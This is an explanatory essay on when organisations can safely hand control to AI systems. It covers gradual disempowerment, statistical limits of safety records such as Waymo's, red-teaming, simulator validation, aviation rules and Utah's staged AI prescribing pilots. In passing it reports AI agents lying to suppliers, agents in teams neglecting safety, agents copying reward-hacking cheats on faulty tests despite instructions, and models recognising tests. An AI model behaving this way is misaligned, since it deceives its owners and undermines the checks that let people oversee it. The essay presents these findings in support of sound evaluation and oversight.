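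The driver and the operators made serious mistakes, so Elish's argument doesn't excuse them. Elish chose the cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens, but they do show how an organisation can keep a human check mainly to protect itself. If the reviewer with 36 seconds per refund misses a fraud, the records will include that reviewer's approval, but probably not who set the workload. The liability cost in the two-firm game changes the firms' behaviour only if the firm pays it, so a law that lets the firm pass it to a reviewer would leave both lenders with their original incentives.

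### Gradual disempowerment

Each of these decisions can make sense for the organisation that takes it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how many such local delegations could add up to a loss of control for humanity as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues call this "gradual disempowerment", and their argument doesn't need an AI that is hostile or seeks power. It has six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
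2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. As the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. The systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Problems in one system spread to others. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying for laws that help it replace more.
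6. If all the systems drift away from what people want, people could permanently lose the power to command resources or influence events, and might struggle even to feed themselves.

The second claim is the most original. Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers. If a state got most of its tax revenue from AI companies, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

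The third claim is plausible as a tendency, but it has exceptions. Some governments that live on oil money give their citizens little say, but Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remains one. Citizens with strong institutions might therefore keep control of a state that no longer depends on their labour, though Norway still needs its people to run nearly everything besides its oil industry.

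In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios treat technology as driving change and society as merely giving way. The scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down. Historically, people have organised against technologies that threatened them, and they act on what they expect as well as what has already happened. Jedlička thinks a major conflict over AI could come well before machines can run everything.

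Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They expect people to resist but think resistance will be hard because each system puts pressure on the others. For instance, voters might try to use the state to protect their jobs while companies use their growing wealth to influence the state. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a fight but doesn't show that people would win it, and warns that the conflict could be very disruptive.

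Another reply is that laws will protect people, but *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that this depends on who enforces them. Contracts and property rights keep a powerful AI trading with people only while it gains more from trade than from breaking the rules. If a few people control the AI through its chips and data centres, everyone else depends on their goodwill. This is a serious problem for the distant future the paper describes, but it applies little to the present, when courts can still fine a company that removes its checks.

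### Who pushes back?

Unions, regulators, insurers and customers have all slowed or reversed handovers of control. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because an AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union disputed this at the country's workplace tribunal, saying calls were rising and team leaders were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had misjudged its needs and let the staff keep their jobs. The contract for American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts goes further and bans fully automated port equipment until 2030.

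A union can rightly object to a bad system, as it did at the bank, but it can also block a good one. The dockworkers' ban applies no matter how safe or efficient the equipment becomes.

Regulators can act quickly when a machine needs a permit. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle. Most software that approves refunds or screens job applicants needs no permit, so an authority usually has to learn of the harm and build a case before it can act.

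Insurers influence companies through price. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A company whose policy contains such a clause pays for those claims itself. This has the same effect as the liability cost in the two-firm game. A discount for companies that can prove their checks work would probably do more to preserve real oversight, because an exclusion treats careful and careless firms alike.

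Some firms have changed course because of poor service. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human agent, but it kept the assistant.

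These reversals followed visible failures. Callers to a bank notice a long wait, and robotaxi accidents make the news. An applicant wrongly rejected by software may never learn that software was involved, so such errors create much less pressure to change course.

Handing over control also gets harder to reverse with time. The Commonwealth Bank could change its mind within weeks because the 45 people were still available. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will take over, even before it does. A bank that waited ten years might have to train new staff from scratch, with few experienced people left to teach them.

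## How long a record would prove a machine safer than a person?

An organisation needs good evidence before it hands over control it can't easily take back, and the most obvious evidence is a track record. The safer a machine is, the longer its record has to be, because rare failures take a long time to show up. Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough to show that they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not far enough to show that they have fewer deaths. An air traffic agent might need 18 years of flights without a disaster, and a fair comparison of shop managers might need more than 500 shops.

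### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails on a share p of its jobs, and each job is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through n jobs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher, fewer than one machine in 20 would have such a clean record. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit and call the shortcut the rule of three.

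*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages. The rule of three puts the share of pages with a typo below 15% (the exact limit is 14%). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon whose first 100 patients all survive an operation can claim only that the death rate is below 3%.

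A single failure makes the limit much worse. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two.

Treating the upper limit as a best guess can also lead to bad decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious limits may backfire when people use them in later calculations. Suppose a machine has processed 100 invoices without a mistake, while clerks get 2% wrong. The upper limit on the machine's error rate is 3%, so a firm that compares this with the clerks' 2% would keep the clerks. But a clerk would process 100 invoices without a mistake only about 13% of the time, so the evidence favours the machine, though not strongly enough to prove that it makes fewer mistakes.

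### From road deaths to air disasters

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. One death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

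Showing that the cars are better than people takes far longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, they would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving it. If it were only 5% lower, they would need 215 billion. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

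Self-driving fleets have grown a lot since 2016. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week by March 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 11 billion would take more than 50 years.

Suppose the public would accept an AI air traffic controller only if it had fewer than one disaster per 100 million flights. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300 million flights without a disaster. The United States has roughly 45,000 flights a day, so it would take about 18 years to reach that number.

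The agent would have to control every flight in the country for those 18 years, which nobody would allow without seeing the evidence first. If it handled a tenth of the flights, it would need about 183 years. One disaster, even one caused by bad luck, would extend the 18 years to 29. The target isn't especially strict, since it would permit a disaster about every six years at current traffic.

The human baseline would also change while the record accumulated. Kalra and Paddock point out that the American road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars got safer. An 18-year record might show only that an air traffic agent was better than the controllers of 18 years earlier.

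### Why nobody can test their way to one in a billion

Some safety requirements are much stricter than this. Airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is less excessive than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

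In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but a good estimate would require more than one failure.

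Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by considering an observer who knows only that a system has run for t hours without a failure. In their model, the chance of it surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A system that has run without failure for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer who already had strong reasons to trust the system could be more confident, but very little of that confidence would come from the test.

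Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, because the common ones turn up first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, running a system nearly 12 times longer while repairing its faults raised the average time between failures less than fourfold.

Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the answer that most versions give. If each version fails once in a million runs and their failures are unrelated, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Copies of one AI model probably share blind spots too, as Claudius and its AI boss did.

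These papers are old, but most of their argument is arithmetic and still holds, with some exceptions. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability meaningfully in at least one case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli also make an exception for systems that make few decisions and can be tested on them quickly. If a program decides once a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. That might be practical for a program that draws up a daily rota, provided the tests resemble real days and another program can check the answers.

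### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo has published the fullest safety record of any machine that has taken over a dangerous job from people. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts every crash in which its car was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault, and compares the totals with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

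| Type of crash | People, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Expected from people | Waymo's total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

The benefit varies a lot by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%, and those involving pedestrians fell by 93%. Rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, probably because a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind.

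The human baseline comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, which aren't part of the comparison. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure, because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that last correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, instead of 82%.

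*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found much the same for injuries. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The researchers had to judge which crashes those were, because companies report minor scrapes that most drivers never would. They found only a 35% reduction in San Francisco and no improvement in Austin, where the sample was small. They couldn't calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

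Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The human figures come from the same areas, which partly answers the objection, but the comparison still leaves out freeways and snow. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence about city streets in warm places, but much weaker evidence about freeways in winter.

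The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is difficult to calculate. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo did use a tougher baseline than the average, comparing Waymo with people driving recent cars with modern safety features. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than that group.

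Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help in confusing situations. Waymo says an outside audit found this arrangement consistent with good practice, but the safety record still reflects the cars and the staff together, so a company that removed the staff to save money couldn't rely on that record.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. This could lower the injury rate, since an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. But Waymo counts injuries to everyone involved in a crash, and airbag deployments, which don't depend on anyone being aboard, show the same 82% reduction. Empty miles matter more when crashes are measured against passenger travel. If half the miles were empty everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger,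 still 64% below the human rate per mile driven.

A more awkward gap is that Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. Police records for human drivers omit the same kind of crash, so the comparison is consistent. But if a robotaxi stopped in a strange place and two other cars collided while avoiding it, that crash would not appear in the table.

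Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even a record with none would be borderline evidence that the cars are safer. Still, a city that had kept the cars off its roads until somebody could compare deaths would have made a poor choice, because on Waymo's figures human drivers would have had 55 more serious crashes than its cars did over the same distance.

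### Near misses in place of disasters

Waymo's injury figures work as a substitute for deaths, which are too rare to compare. Air traffic has a similar substitute in loss of separation, when two aircraft come closer than the minimum distance. As an invented example, suppose human controllers have one loss of separation per 10,000 flights and one in 10,000 of those losses ends in disaster. That gives one disaster per 100 million flights, the target used above. If an agent halved the losses, about 200,000 flights would give a good chance of detecting the improvement. That is less than a week of American traffic, compared with 18 years for disasters.

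Counting near misses instead of disasters works only if near misses lead to disaster equally often for machines and people. Suppose the agent has half as many losses of separation as human controllers, but one in 1,000 of them ends in disaster, compared with one in 10,000 for the controllers. The agent would look twice as safe while causing five times as many disasters. This could happen if it handled ordinary traffic well but did something bizarre when a radio failed.

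Waymo's own figures show that the ratio of injury crashes to serious ones can differ between people and machines. People have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one, while Waymo has about 60, though its figure is rough because it had so few serious crashes. The injury figures therefore understate how much Waymo reduces serious harm, but they could easily have overstated it. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, a kind of failure that a count of minor collisions would hardly have predicted.

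A substitute measure can also stop working once developers train a machine to do well on it. An agent that loses points whenever aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other might learn to keep them only 5.1 miles apart. The Bluebird agents had no losses of separation in their exams but still failed on safety, because they sometimes left too little margin. Grading each near miss by how close it came to disaster would help, because the total would be a poor guide to safety if an agent had fewer near misses than people but a larger share of very close ones.

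### A new model every few months

A safety record applies only to the version of the software that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini stress that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to the damage a bad repair can do. To regain full confidence, engineers would have to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because most of the miles are recent and splitting them would leave too few for each version. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service has been safe so far, but less so for judging next month's release. At 4 million miles a week, a version that stays on the road for three months covers about 52 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 196 injury crashes, 11 serious ones and less than one death. Waymo could therefore check each version for injuries,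 and roughly for serious injuries, but not for deaths.

AI companies now replace their leading models every few months. If an air traffic agent ran on a model that changed only once a year, each version would handle at most about 16 million flights, and none would run long enough to build the 18-year record. A year without a disaster would only show that the disaster rate was below one in 5.5 million flights, a limit nearly 20 times the target rate.

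The more a system changes, the less of its old record carries over. Littlewood and Strigini see some value in small improvements to parts whose effects on the rest of the system are simple and well understood. Replacing an AI model is rarely such a small, well-understood change. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, was more honest than its predecessors in the vending machine simulation but much easier to defraud.

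A developer's history offers a little more reassurance. If all n earlier releases were safe and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one is safe. After eight safe releases, that is 90%. This might be enough for software that recommends stock levels, but a one-in-ten chance of an unsafe release is far too high for air traffic control.

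An organisation could instead keep an old version for years and let its record grow. It would miss improvements, including safety ones, and might end up with a machine that has a long record but is worse than a new one. That may be a good trade-off for narrow jobs such as cooling a data centre. The trade-off is harder to accept for AI agents, which have been improving quickly.

### How many shops would it take?

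Managers can be judged without waiting for a rare disaster, because their results arrive every month. But luck affects those results so much that a good manager can look bad, so the losses at a single AI-run shop or café can't settle whether machines manage worse than people.

A fair test would assign shops to machines and people at random, n shops to each, and compare their average profit margins after a year. If margins typically vary by σ from shop to shop, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 95% confidence, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives 15.7(σ/δ)², which statisticians round up:

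n = 16(σ/δ)²

If margins vary by 20 percentage points between shops and the machine would raise them by 5, the test needs 16 × (20/5)² = 256 shops run by machines and another 256 run by people.

| True difference in margin | Shops run by machines | Shops run by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 64 | 64 |
| 5 points | 256 | 256 |
| 2 points | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 6,400 | 6,400 |

Five points is a big difference. Many supermarkets earn a margin of only a few per cent, so a manager who added one point would be excellent. Supermarkets' margins probably also vary by less than 20 points, though. In the earlier example of a 2% gain in profit against luck of 10%, 200 shop-years per method would give only about an even chance of detecting the gain, and an 80% chance would require 400 shop-years.

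A company can test fewer shops if it accounts for each shop's past results. If last year's margins explain 64% of the variation in this year's, only 36% is left as noise, and the test needs about 93 shops per group instead of 256. The company still has to assign shops at random, because it would learn very little if it gave the machine its best or worst ones. Few firms own enough similar shops for such a test, but a large chain or franchise could run one.

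Even 256 shops run by one AI model are in a sense a single manager tested 256 times. A trick that fools the model in one shop may work in all of them the same week, whereas 256 people would fall for different tricks. The formula assumes that shops succeed or fail independently, so it would overstate the certainty of the result. Using several models would help, but the company would then need enough shops for each.

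The average margin also might not reveal a rare decision that ruins a shop. If none of the 256 machine-run shops made such a decision during the year, the rule of three would put the risk below about 1.2% per shop per year. A chain that then gave the machine 1,000 shops could still lose up to about 12 a year. By the time the trial ended, a newer model would probably have replaced the one tested.

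## What must be shown besides a good record?

A good record shows how a machine performed with the conditions, users and colleagues it happened to have. Before handing over control, an owner also needs to know how it behaves in unfamiliar conditions, when someone tries to trick it, when its goals conflict, and when it works alongside copies of itself. Testers can create these situations instead of waiting 18 years for them to occur. The owner also needs a way to take back control.

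### Conditions the machine hasn't met

An agent can have a good average because it has mostly worked in easy conditions. Suppose it makes a dangerous mistake on one flight in 100,000 in ordinary weather and one in 1,000 in storms, and storms affect 2% of flights. Its overall rate is about three in 100,000, and two-thirds of the mistakes happen in storms. A trial during a summer without storms would measure only about a third of the true rate.

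One remedy is to test the agent on conditions kept out of its training. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes how Project Bluebird could do this for its air traffic agents. The team could hold back some sectors of British airspace or periods of traffic, and generate artificial scenarios for rare events such as storms. Software would also check whether live traffic stayed within the range the system was built for. If it didn't, the software would warn the agent not to trust its predictions, and the agent could hand back control.

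A tester should count how often the agent fails outside its operating range and how often it fails to notice that it is outside. The agent also has to give warning early. If it hands back control as a storm arrives, an air traffic controller must take over a full sector just when the traffic is hardest to manage.

### Users who want it to fail

Attackers repeat whatever works, so the failures they cause don't occur at some average rate the way accidents do. If one wording in 10,000 gets a refund agent to pay out wrongly, ordinary customers will rarely use it by chance, but someone who finds it can use it all day and post it online. A clean record with honest customers is therefore little evidence of how the agent will handle dishonest ones, and the rule of three can't put a limit on how often they will succeed.

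The usual test is red-teaming, in which people try to break the system before criminals do. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does this itself before it lets a company try out AI in healthcare, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. An outside red team also tested an AI from the start-up Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions in the state, and found possible weaknesses under hostile use. According to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the AI from dispensing controlled drugs without authorisation.

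Typical users are the wrong group for judging a hostile test. The hard stop protects better because it limits what even a successful attacker can get. A spending limit does the same for a shop agent.

### Goals that conflict

An AI may pursue the number in its instructions rather than what its owner wants, as the vending machine agents did when they lied to suppliers. An owner can check for this by giving the AI two conflicting goals and seeing which one it gives up.

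In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a task of this kind: write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

In the test group, 28 of the 100 patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, which costs an average of $1,445 per patient even if the program treats nobody by mistake. Keeping to the budget of $1,000 per patient allows only 14 treatments, so at least half of the sepsis patients would die. Most owners would presumably rather break the budget, but that wasn't in the instructions. A firm that runs such a test should first write down which target matters more, because its managers may disagree.

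Models can recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test may not predict good behaviour in use.

### Many copies of one model

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong and a firm has a second agent check them. If the second agent misses 1% of those mistakes, one in 10,000 decisions is wrong and goes uncaught. If the second agent is a copy that shares half of the first agent's blind spots, the figure is about 50 in 10,000. The firm can measure the overlap by giving both agents the same cases separately and counting how often both fail.

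Copies can also behave worse together than any of them would alone. In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager agent split the work among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, 3 points. So we can't safely predict how a team will behave from a single agent's record or from a team's record on another task.

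Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They less often ran the finished version on real data, noticed that it missed patients, or tried to fix it. Across five models, the average gap was 24 points, and it fell to 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The same behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

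Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. All the models were from Anthropic, so other companies' models may need something different.

Cheating can also spread among AI agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and instructed them not to cheat. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of those working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

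An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the shared record cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and two after a second warning.

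Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every honest answer failed the faulty test, so the agents had an unusually strong reason to copy the cheat. The model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, a chain whose shop agents share notes should plant one bad example and count how many agents follow it. The results also suggest deleting rejected work from shared records, because labelling it as rejected isn't enough.

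### How faithful is the simulator?

Nobody can order a storm over London, so many of these tests have to run in a simulator. Their results are only as good as its resemblance to the real thing. Keane and colleagues set out how to establish this for Bluebird's digital twin of British airspace, using four comparisons that build on one another:

1. the data fed into the twin against the real airspace;
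2. the twin's replay of past traffic against that data;
3. its predicted flight paths against the replay;
4. the agents' performance in the twin against the standards human controllers have to meet.

This order helps the team find where an error comes from. They measure how far each aircraft's predicted position is from its real one along its track, to the side and in height, both after six seconds and over the interval between one instruction and the next. The predictions must at least beat the industry's standard model. They must also be good enough for each aircraft type and manoeuvre separately, because a good average could hide poor predictions for, say, descending Boeing 737s.

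Two 737s can descend differently, so the twin also has to reproduce that variation. If it gives a range that should contain the real value 95% of the time, the team checks that it does. If the range contained only 80% of real values, the twin would train agents on flights that vary too little.

For descending 737-800s, the distributions of simulated and real times to the bottom of the descent are about 32 seconds apart by one measure. Keane and colleagues set no fixed threshold for failure here and start by checking whether the distributions look similar. A more useful threshold would depend on the agent. The team could rerun an agent's exam with descents 32 seconds shorter and longer, and treat the error as too large if the examiners' verdict changed.

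The twin has other gaps. Its probabilistic predictor was trained on data from three summer months of 2019, and the twin can't yet represent holding patterns or storms, though storms are planned for future work. Keane and colleagues claim only to have listed the evidence they need to prove that the twin is accurate enough. For now, a good result in the twin is reasonable evidence about performance in ordinary traffic but weak evidence about performance in a winter storm.

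### Safety cases and Europe's aviation rules

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Keane and colleagues' framework has the same form, though its main claim is about accuracy. The person making the case starts with a claim such as "this agent can safely approve refunds of up to $50 without review", divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. They also write down their assumptions, for example that no customer can open several accounts, so that a sceptic can challenge a specific part of the argument.

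A long argument can be weaker than it looks. If it depends on four independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%. Developers also usually write their own safety cases and choose the evidence, so an owner should pay someone else to look for flaws.

In European aviation, how much a developer has to show depends on what the AI does. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels:

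| Level | What the AI does | What the 2024 guidance asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | Informs or advises a person who decides | Complete and representative data, separate data for testing, stated uncertainty, and displays that suit the user |
| 2: teaming | Makes and carries out some decisions under a person's oversight | The same, plus a clear division of work and enough explanation for the person to follow events and step in |
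| 3: advanced automation | Acts with little or no supervision | Not yet covered |

Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between levels 2 and 3, so the guidance only partly covers them. They also note that AI that keeps learning while in use doesn't fit current certification at all, because the approved system would keep changing.

The rules are still drafts. In November 2025 EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first proposal, which covers assistance and teaming (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the requirements to the rules for each branch of aviation. When EASA (2026) described its approach to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, it still listed both the first proposal and the third edition of its guidance as proposed. An expert quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*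 advises flight schools to start with level 1 systems in the meantime. That is sensible because schools can learn how well people and AI work together while a person still makes every decision.

### Utah's staged handover

In a staged handover, a machine gains authority step by step, and each step depends on the results of the one before. A clear example began in Utah on 5 October 2026, when the state let the start-up Nolla Health use AI to prescribe acne treatments. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI picks from a list of approved creams and other skin treatments. It doesn't handle severe acne.

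ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient gets it, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. For up to 500 more patients, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews every case afterwards, which is level 7. After that, a physician reviews a monthly 10% sample and every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passes to a person. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) says the samples are weekly. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

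To estimate what each stage could detect, suppose each patient gets one prescription and reviewers recognise every harmful one. The pilot lasts a year and the first two stages take at least 12 weeks, which leaves about nine months for the third. If the AI treats 1,000 patients a month in that stage, the 10% samples will cover 900 of the 9,000 patients.

| Stage | Prescriptions reviewed | Highest harm rate that fits a clean record | Chance of seeing any harm if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
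|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | 100 | 3% | 10% |
| Review afterwards | 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| Samples | 900 | 0.33% | 59% |
| All three | 1,500 | 0.2% | 78% |

The first stage can expose a system that is badly wrong, but it will probably miss a rare danger. If 1 in 1,000 prescriptions were harmful, the AI would write about nine harmful ones during the third stage, and the random samples would contain about one. Reviewing every reported side effect should catch more, at least if the patient notices the harm. These limits seem acceptable for acne cream but would be far too loose for blood thinners.

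With only 100 patients, the 95% requirement is also an imprecise test. An AI that physicians would agree with 90% of the time has about a 6% chance of passing. Nolla says physicians agree with its system more than 96% of the time, but a system at exactly 96% would have about a 21% chance of failing.

An AI can agree with physicians and still be wrong, and its agreement rate is hard to judge without knowing how often physicians agree with each other. If two physicians agree on 99% of cases, an AI that agrees with them on 95% causes five times as many disagreements as a second physician would. If they agree on only 90%, the same AI is doing very well. Utah's AI office sensibly expects companies to publish the AI's disagreement rate next to a measured rate for pairs of people. Physicians who see the AI's answer first may also go along with it, so it would be better if they wrote their own prescription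 before looking. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that one of the physicians overseeing the pilot is Nolla's chief medical adviser, so the state should want some reviewers with no tie to the company.

Utah has set stricter conditions for Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. A clean record over these 1,250 requests would put the harm rate below 0.24%.

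Doctronic's pilot shows that the state doesn't move companies up on a fixed schedule. In April, three months after the pilot was announced, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it, complaining that nobody had consulted the board. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because it can reveal a wrong dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. The state refused, and a physician was still signing every renewal in late May, according to Medical Economics' *Utah's AI prescription pilot survives pushback* (2026). Having a physician sign each renewal made the pilot safe enough to continue but didn't answer the board's objection, which matters most once physicians stop signing. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, told KSL that members of the board did help develop the Nolla pilot (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

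### Taking control back

A human fallback needs enough capacity to cope if the AI fails. Doctronic's system passes 28% of its cases to human clinicians, Medical Economics reports, so its fallback is in regular use. But if the system received 10,000 requests a month, clinicians would normally handle 2,800. If the AI failed, they would have to handle all 10,000, more than three and a half times their usual load. The company needs extra clinicians on call or a way to decide which patients can wait.

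The staff also need to be able to do the work. People may lose skills they stop using, so an owner could have staff handle some ordinary cases without the AI and compare their results with those from before the handover. Practising only on the cases the AI rejects isn't enough, because those are unusual.

The only convincing way to test a shutdown is to shut the system down. An owner can do this on a quiet day, then a busy one, and finally without warning the staff, while measuring how long people take to regain control and how much work piles up. An AI agent that directs air traffic would need to pass these tests in a simulator before anyone tried them with real aircraft.

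Finally, someone has to be legally accountable. Utah's agreement with Legion suspends some licensing rules but leaves patients free to sue if the AI harms them, and the state checks each company's insurance. But the state can also offer to cap a company's penalties, which weakens the pressure from regulators. Federal law is less clear, and an owner should want answers before any patient is harmed. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review, and whether federal law lets an AI prescribe at all.

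### The cost of waiting

Demanding more proof can lead to avoidable deaths when people do the job worse than the machine would. But suppose people handle 100,000 medical cases a year and make 100 fatal mistakes, while a machine has an 80% chance of making 60 a year and a 20% chance of making 300. Handing over every case at once would cause 108 deaths a year on average, slightly more than waiting.

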